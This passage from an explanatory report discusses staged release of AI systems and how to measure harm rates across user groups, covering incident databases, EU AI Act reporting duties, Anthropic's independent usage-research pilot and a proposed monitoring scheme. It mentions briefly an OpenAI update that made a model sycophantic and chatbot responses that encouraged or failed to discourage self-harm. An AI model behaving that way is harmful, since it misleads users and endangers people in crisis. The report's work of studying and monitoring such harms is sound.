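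Some also had more time to prepare than others. The two companies and the US government knew first, and the British agency learned of the discovery through classified channels. The companies are keeping the exact dates secret, so outsiders can't tell how long others went without the warning. Large organisations with specialist staff will probably switch sooner than small ones.

### Four possible first groups

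The best group to give access first depends on the harm in question. Defenders are a sensible choice for a model that could help attackers, but their use would reveal little about emotional dependence. The comparison below is an inference from how each group would use a system, because no study has compared all four.

| First group | What it would reveal | What it could miss | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
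| Willing enthusiasts | Faults, unexpected uses and effects of heavy use | Harm to reluctant or less skilled users | People who are already ahead |
| A representative sample | Typical benefits and common harms | Rare harms and harms to small groups | A cross-section of the public |
| Defenders | Security flaws, and how fast people can fix them | Emotional harm and everyday mistakes | The chosen organisations, then users of their software |
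| Vulnerable users under protection | Harm to people at high risk, and whether safeguards work for them | How common the harm is among everyone else | Vulnerable people who use the system later |

Enthusiasts are the easiest users to recruit and the most likely to report a fault in detail. They are a reasonable choice for testing an unfinished agent if they have backups of their files. Their satisfaction is weak evidence of how people who never wanted the agent will respond to it.

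A representative sample corrects this, but it may contain few of the people most likely to be hurt. Suppose that 1% of users are vulnerable to a harm that affects one in 500 of them during a trial. A representative sample of 10,000 people would include about 100 vulnerable users and would have an 18% chance of showing at least one case. A trial that recruited 2,000 vulnerable people would have a 98% chance.

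A trial with vulnerable people would deliberately expose them to an AI system that might harm them, so it should come only after other tests suggest that serious harm is unlikely. Participants would need to give informed consent, see a clinician regularly and be able to stop at any time. A comparison group without the system would help show whether it caused any change. The clinician visits could hide some harm, because a person with a weekly appointment may cope better than someone alone at home. But if companies leave vulnerable people out of every trial, these people will first use the system after release, when there may be nobody checking on them.

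A company can give different groups first access to different features. It could give defenders access to a model's hacking abilities while a representative sample tries the ordinary chatbot, and then run a protected trial before adding a companion feature.

### Privilege, rivals and default rollouts

Staged access can entrench those who already have advantages. Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's largest technology firms, while most hospitals and water companies had to wait. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, so its roughly 200 partners in June were at most about 0.1% of them. OpenAI also staged its release of Astra, which went first to vetted organisations, with paying customers to follow within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).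 Even this short wait annoyed users, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

Early access is easier to justify when it also benefits people outside the group that receives it. A security fix for Firefox protects everyone who installs it, whereas a bank with early access to a better trading model keeps the profit. Companies could publish their selection criteria, name the organisations they choose when this is safe, and reserve places for small ones. Funding also matters. Anthropic offered Glasswing users up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups (Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*), but there turned out to be too few people to fix the flaws.

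Rivals can cut short a stage of restricted access by releasing similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic joined more than 100 companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, permanently ends restricted access because nobody can recall every copy.

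Unlike AI companies, Acemoglu and Lensman's planner has no competitors. A single company can't hold back a technology for 40 years, and its delay may protect nobody once an equally capable model is freely available. Staging access is still worthwhile if defenders use the adaptation buffer well. Competition also doesn't always force companies to abandon caution, since OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

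Turning a feature on by default for all users at once skips staged release, as happened with Grok's image editing. A company could instead turn the feature on for a random 1% of accounts, check for harm, and then expand. Unlike a trial of volunteers, this would include reluctant users and people who pay no attention to AI. The company could also turn the feature off again, and Gans finds that learning through use works best when this is possible.

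People chosen at random have not volunteered, so the company should tell them about the feature and let them refuse it, even though refusals would make the sample less representative. Users could also harm bystanders, who can't opt out and whose complaints may never appear in the company's data. Turning off a feature like Grok's would not remove the images that users had already shared.

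## Tracking harm as the user population changes

A company that releases a system in stages needs to know, before each new stage, how often the system harms the people who already have it. After a full release, it needs to know whether newer users are harmed more often than earlier ones. The company can't learn either from a count of harmful events alone, because the count also rises when more people use the system or report harm.

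### What a harm rate needs

A useful harm rate requires a count of events, a measure of exposure that matches those events, and a breakdown of both by segment. If the events are harms to teenagers, for example, the exposure must be teenagers' use, not everyone's.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) gives a template for tracking harm: among a given group with an opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur in a given period? The paper applies this to conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The harmful event is a response that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

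| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

The number of harmful responses rose, but they became rarer per conversation. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", although after allowing for uncertainty they give that label a probability of only 59%.

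The estimate can't detect a change in the mix of users. It applies OpenAI's figure for the share of users with signs of suicidal planning to every chatbot and every month, so estimated exposure rises in proportion to the number of users. The table would look the same if newer users were more likely to be in crisis. The falling share of harmful responses comes from OpenAI's tests of successive models, not from observed conversations.

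Breaking down harm rates by segment matters because the overall rate can fall while one group's rate rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teenagers and adults each use a chatbot for one million user-months, with 20 harms per 100,000 user-months among teenagers and two among adults. A year later, the teenagers' rate has risen to 30 and adult use has grown to nine million user-months, while teenagers' use and the adult rate are unchanged. The overall rate has fallen from 11 to 4.8.

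### Why raw incident counts mislead

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating clusters of these incidents as a sign of how often harm occurs. For example, 14 of the 25 incidents grouped under political influence concern Kosovo because Atherton, who edits the database, searched back through the local press there. Some other incidents added that quarter are dated 2020 and 2021.

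Incident counts also depend on how much attention journalists pay. Atherton told TIME that the long-run rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny. A separate monitor run by the OECD lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD notes that incidents have had more coverage lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that journalists may lose interest in individual incidents as AI becomes routine. If they do, counts could fall while harm grows.

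Self-driving cars are one of the few AI systems for which news-based incident counts can be checked against better records. California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with the database's self-driving incidents and found a monthly correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although the state recorded at least one collision in every month.

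Abraham and colleagues also found that the number of incidents stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024 while the number per million miles appeared to fall. They attribute the incidents to growing use rather than worsening safety. But the apparent fall is weak evidence that the cars became safer, because a trend at least this strong would arise by chance about 27% of the time if the true rate had been constant.

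### What each data source covers

No single source covers every kind of harm or every group of people.

| Source | People it covers | People it misses | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company usage logs | Users of one company's products | Non-users, bystanders and users of rival products | Days to months |
| Representative surveys | Users and non-users | Small groups, and people too ill or unwilling to answer | Weeks to months |
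| Clinical and police records | People who seek treatment or report a crime | Everyone else, and cases where nobody mentions AI | Months to a year or more |
| Public incident reports | People whose cases reach the news or the courts | People with slow, private or ordinary harms | A day to several months |

Company logs are the fastest source of data and the only one with a detailed record of exposure. OpenAI recognised within days that an update had made its model sycophantic. But logs don't record what happens after a conversation, and one company's logs may show only part of a person's chatbot use.

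Surveys can include people who have never used AI, but they rarely capture uncommon harms. If a harm affected one adult in 10,000, a survey of 5,119 people, the size of Pew's, would have a 60% chance of including nobody affected.

Clinical records can confirm that someone became ill. When staff also record every exposure, researchers can calculate a reliable rate of harm. *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents*, for instance, uses records from 37 heart-scanning laboratories to calculate reactions per 10,000 doses of a drug given during scans. No hospital records its patients' hours with a chatbot in this way. Clinical research can also be slow. Vanderbilt's search for AI-related psychosis covered notes up to April 2026, with results published that October.

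Police records can reveal harm to people who don't use AI, but only if victims realise that a crime occurred and report it. Data on how often people are targeted are even harder to find, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed ones go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues lacked the data to classify the trend in either AI-enabled cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

Incident databases describe individual cases in useful detail but favour sudden, dramatic events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependency is probably undercounted because it rarely produces a single reportable event. Every case in the study came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, so the data contain no child's own account. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.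 Reporting delays range from a median of one day for recent deepfakes to an average of 170 days for self-driving incidents in the study by Abraham and colleagues.

### Outside researchers and Claude's usage data

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which outside researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR designed their own studies of how people use Claude. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the pilot as probably the first programme of its kind to lead to public, independent studies.

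Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic ran the data collection on its own servers and paid for it. The outside researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Anthropic's software then grouped the answers. The researchers received a description of each group and its size, but never saw the conversations themselves.

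The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford team's early results link Claude's warmth to users being more positive, and its refusals or disagreement to users pushing back, though the results don't show which came first. METR's preliminary analysis suggests that newer models save programmers more time than older ones.

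The groups were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended categories in each study. The company also withheld all the answers to one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

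The outside groups therefore chose the questions but depended on Anthropic to answer them. Anthropic had also picked groups it already knew and trusted. Anthropic excluded from the studies business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and companies that connect Claude to their own software, so the studies missed much of the use of AI at work.

The pilot's method is poorly suited to measuring harm rates. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to name a problem even when a conversation is ordinary, and that the open-ended categories can't be used to measure how common a harm is. Each study also drew a separate sample from a short period and did not follow users over time. The samples gave extra weight to heavy users, as other usage logs do.

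### The comparison with drug safety

Medicine faces a similar problem with changing populations. Trials before a drug is approved often exclude pregnant women, frail older people and patients with several illnesses, many of whom may take the drug later. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of suspected side effects after approval.

Reports of adverse drug reactions can mislead in some of the same ways as reports of AI incidents. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* describes the Weber effect, in which reports peak one to two years after a drug reaches the market and then decline. A regulator might conclude that the drug had become safer when doctors had merely stopped reporting familiar reactions.

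Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Diverging Safety Signals* examined European reports on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Reports on nusinersen peaked at the end of the second year, but reports on the other two didn't follow that pattern. Even a decline in reports like nusinersen's could have other causes, such as patients switching to a different drug.

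There is little reason to expect reports about an AI product to follow the same curve. A drug keeps the same active ingredient, whereas a company may replace a chatbot's model several times in two years, so a fall in reports could reflect a safer model, less press interest or both. Drug researchers who don't know how many patients took a drug can use the quantity shipped instead, as the Japanese study did. AI companies have equivalent figures but publish few of them. Many people who use chatbots for emotional support have no doctor who knows about it and could report a bad reaction.

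### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents under two sets of rules. One covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The other covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the maximum fine under the current text as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

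Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Reporting for high-risk systems begins on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The Commission's guidance on these reports is still a draft.

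| Result of the incident | Deadline in the code for general-purpose models | Deadline for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, including to mental health | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the code, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company's report must include "the victim or affected group" to the best of the company's knowledge. The article on high-risk systems has no such requirement.

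Neither set of rules requires reports to include the number of people in the affected group who used the system, so regulators can't calculate a harm rate from the reports alone. The public will know even less, because Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish the reports.

The number of reports will probably jump when the high-risk rules take effect, even if harm stays the same. Something similar seems to have happened with drugs. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes a rise in German reports on ADHD medicines in 2017 and 2018 to a law that widened what companies had to report.

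### A monitoring scheme

A workable scheme could combine the segment indicators, standing panel and preset thresholds described above, though nobody appears to have tested them together.

| Segment | Events to count | Exposure | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who joined in each year, after the same number of months | Signs of crisis or dependence | User-months | Company logs |
| Heavy users | The same signs | Hours of use | Company logs and the panel |
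| Teenagers | Harmful responses to requests for support | Conversations seeking support | Company logs, checked against clinical records |
| Isolated people | Declines in wellbeing | Hours of use | The panel |
| Bystanders | Fraud losses and abusive images | People at risk | The panel and police records |

Researchers would question the same panel every three months, including many people who don't use AI. Some of these people would start using it during the study, so researchers would have a record of their wellbeing from before they started. Those who never started would provide a comparison and could report harm caused by other people's use. In a panel of 20,000, a segment that makes up 5% of the population would have about 1,000 members. If one in 100 of them came to harm each quarter, researchers would find about ten cases a quarter. They would almost never find a harm that affects one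 person in 100,000, so they would still need logs and clinical records to study rare harms.

Thresholds would link the results to decisions about access. The EU code's examples of safety measures include gradually widening access in response to monitoring, but the code doesn't give a harm rate at which a company should stop. Suppose a company and its regulator decide that no segment should have more than 20 cases of a given harm per million user-months. At exactly that rate, a segment would have three cases on average in 150,000 user-months.

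| Cases in the segment | Decision | Chance of this result if the rate is exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Widen the release | 5% |
| 1 to 6 | Keep the release at its current size and collect more data | 92% |
| 7 or more | Pause the release and investigate | 3% |

The company would widen the release only when every segment had passed. If ten segments were all exactly at the limit, there would be a 29% chance of at least one triggering a pause, so the company might raise the pause threshold slightly as it added segments. A single credible case of a harm as severe as death should lead to an investigation. The company should also watch the total number of harms, since the number of victims can grow even while the rate falls.

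These thresholds suit harms that a company can stop by withdrawing a feature, but they would do little about reduced hiring, which depends on many employers and may take years to appear.

### Privacy, cost and gaming

Privacy protections can hide some of the people the scheme is meant to protect. Anthropic discards any category with too few users, which helps protect their identities but could also remove a small group in crisis from the data. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot's data and failed, though they linked one category to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum category size substantially. Panel members could instead consent to share their records with researchers in a secure setting, although people with the most to hide would probably refuse.

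The work would also be expensive. Anthropic found its pilot slow and resource-intensive even with three partners and no follow-up. Paying 20,000 panel members $10 for each of four annual questionnaires would cost $800,000 a year, before staff and recruitment costs. A shared panel covering several companies' products would be cheaper than separate ones and also follow people who switch between chatbots.

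Outsiders could try to distort the results by planting conversations. Anthropic considers this impractical because it reveals the sampling period only after a study ends, and a few planted conversations would have little effect among millions of others. A company has easier ways to make its own figures look better. If it counted 200 million registered accounts as exposure when only 100 million were active, its reported harm rate would halve. It could also narrow the definition of a harm or stop looking for it.

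An independent body could reduce these risks by setting the definitions before each stage and checking a sample of the company's calculations. It would also need to avoid punishing companies for better detection. If a new detector finds twice as many cases, running it on older conversations would show whether harm had increased or the company had been missing half the cases.
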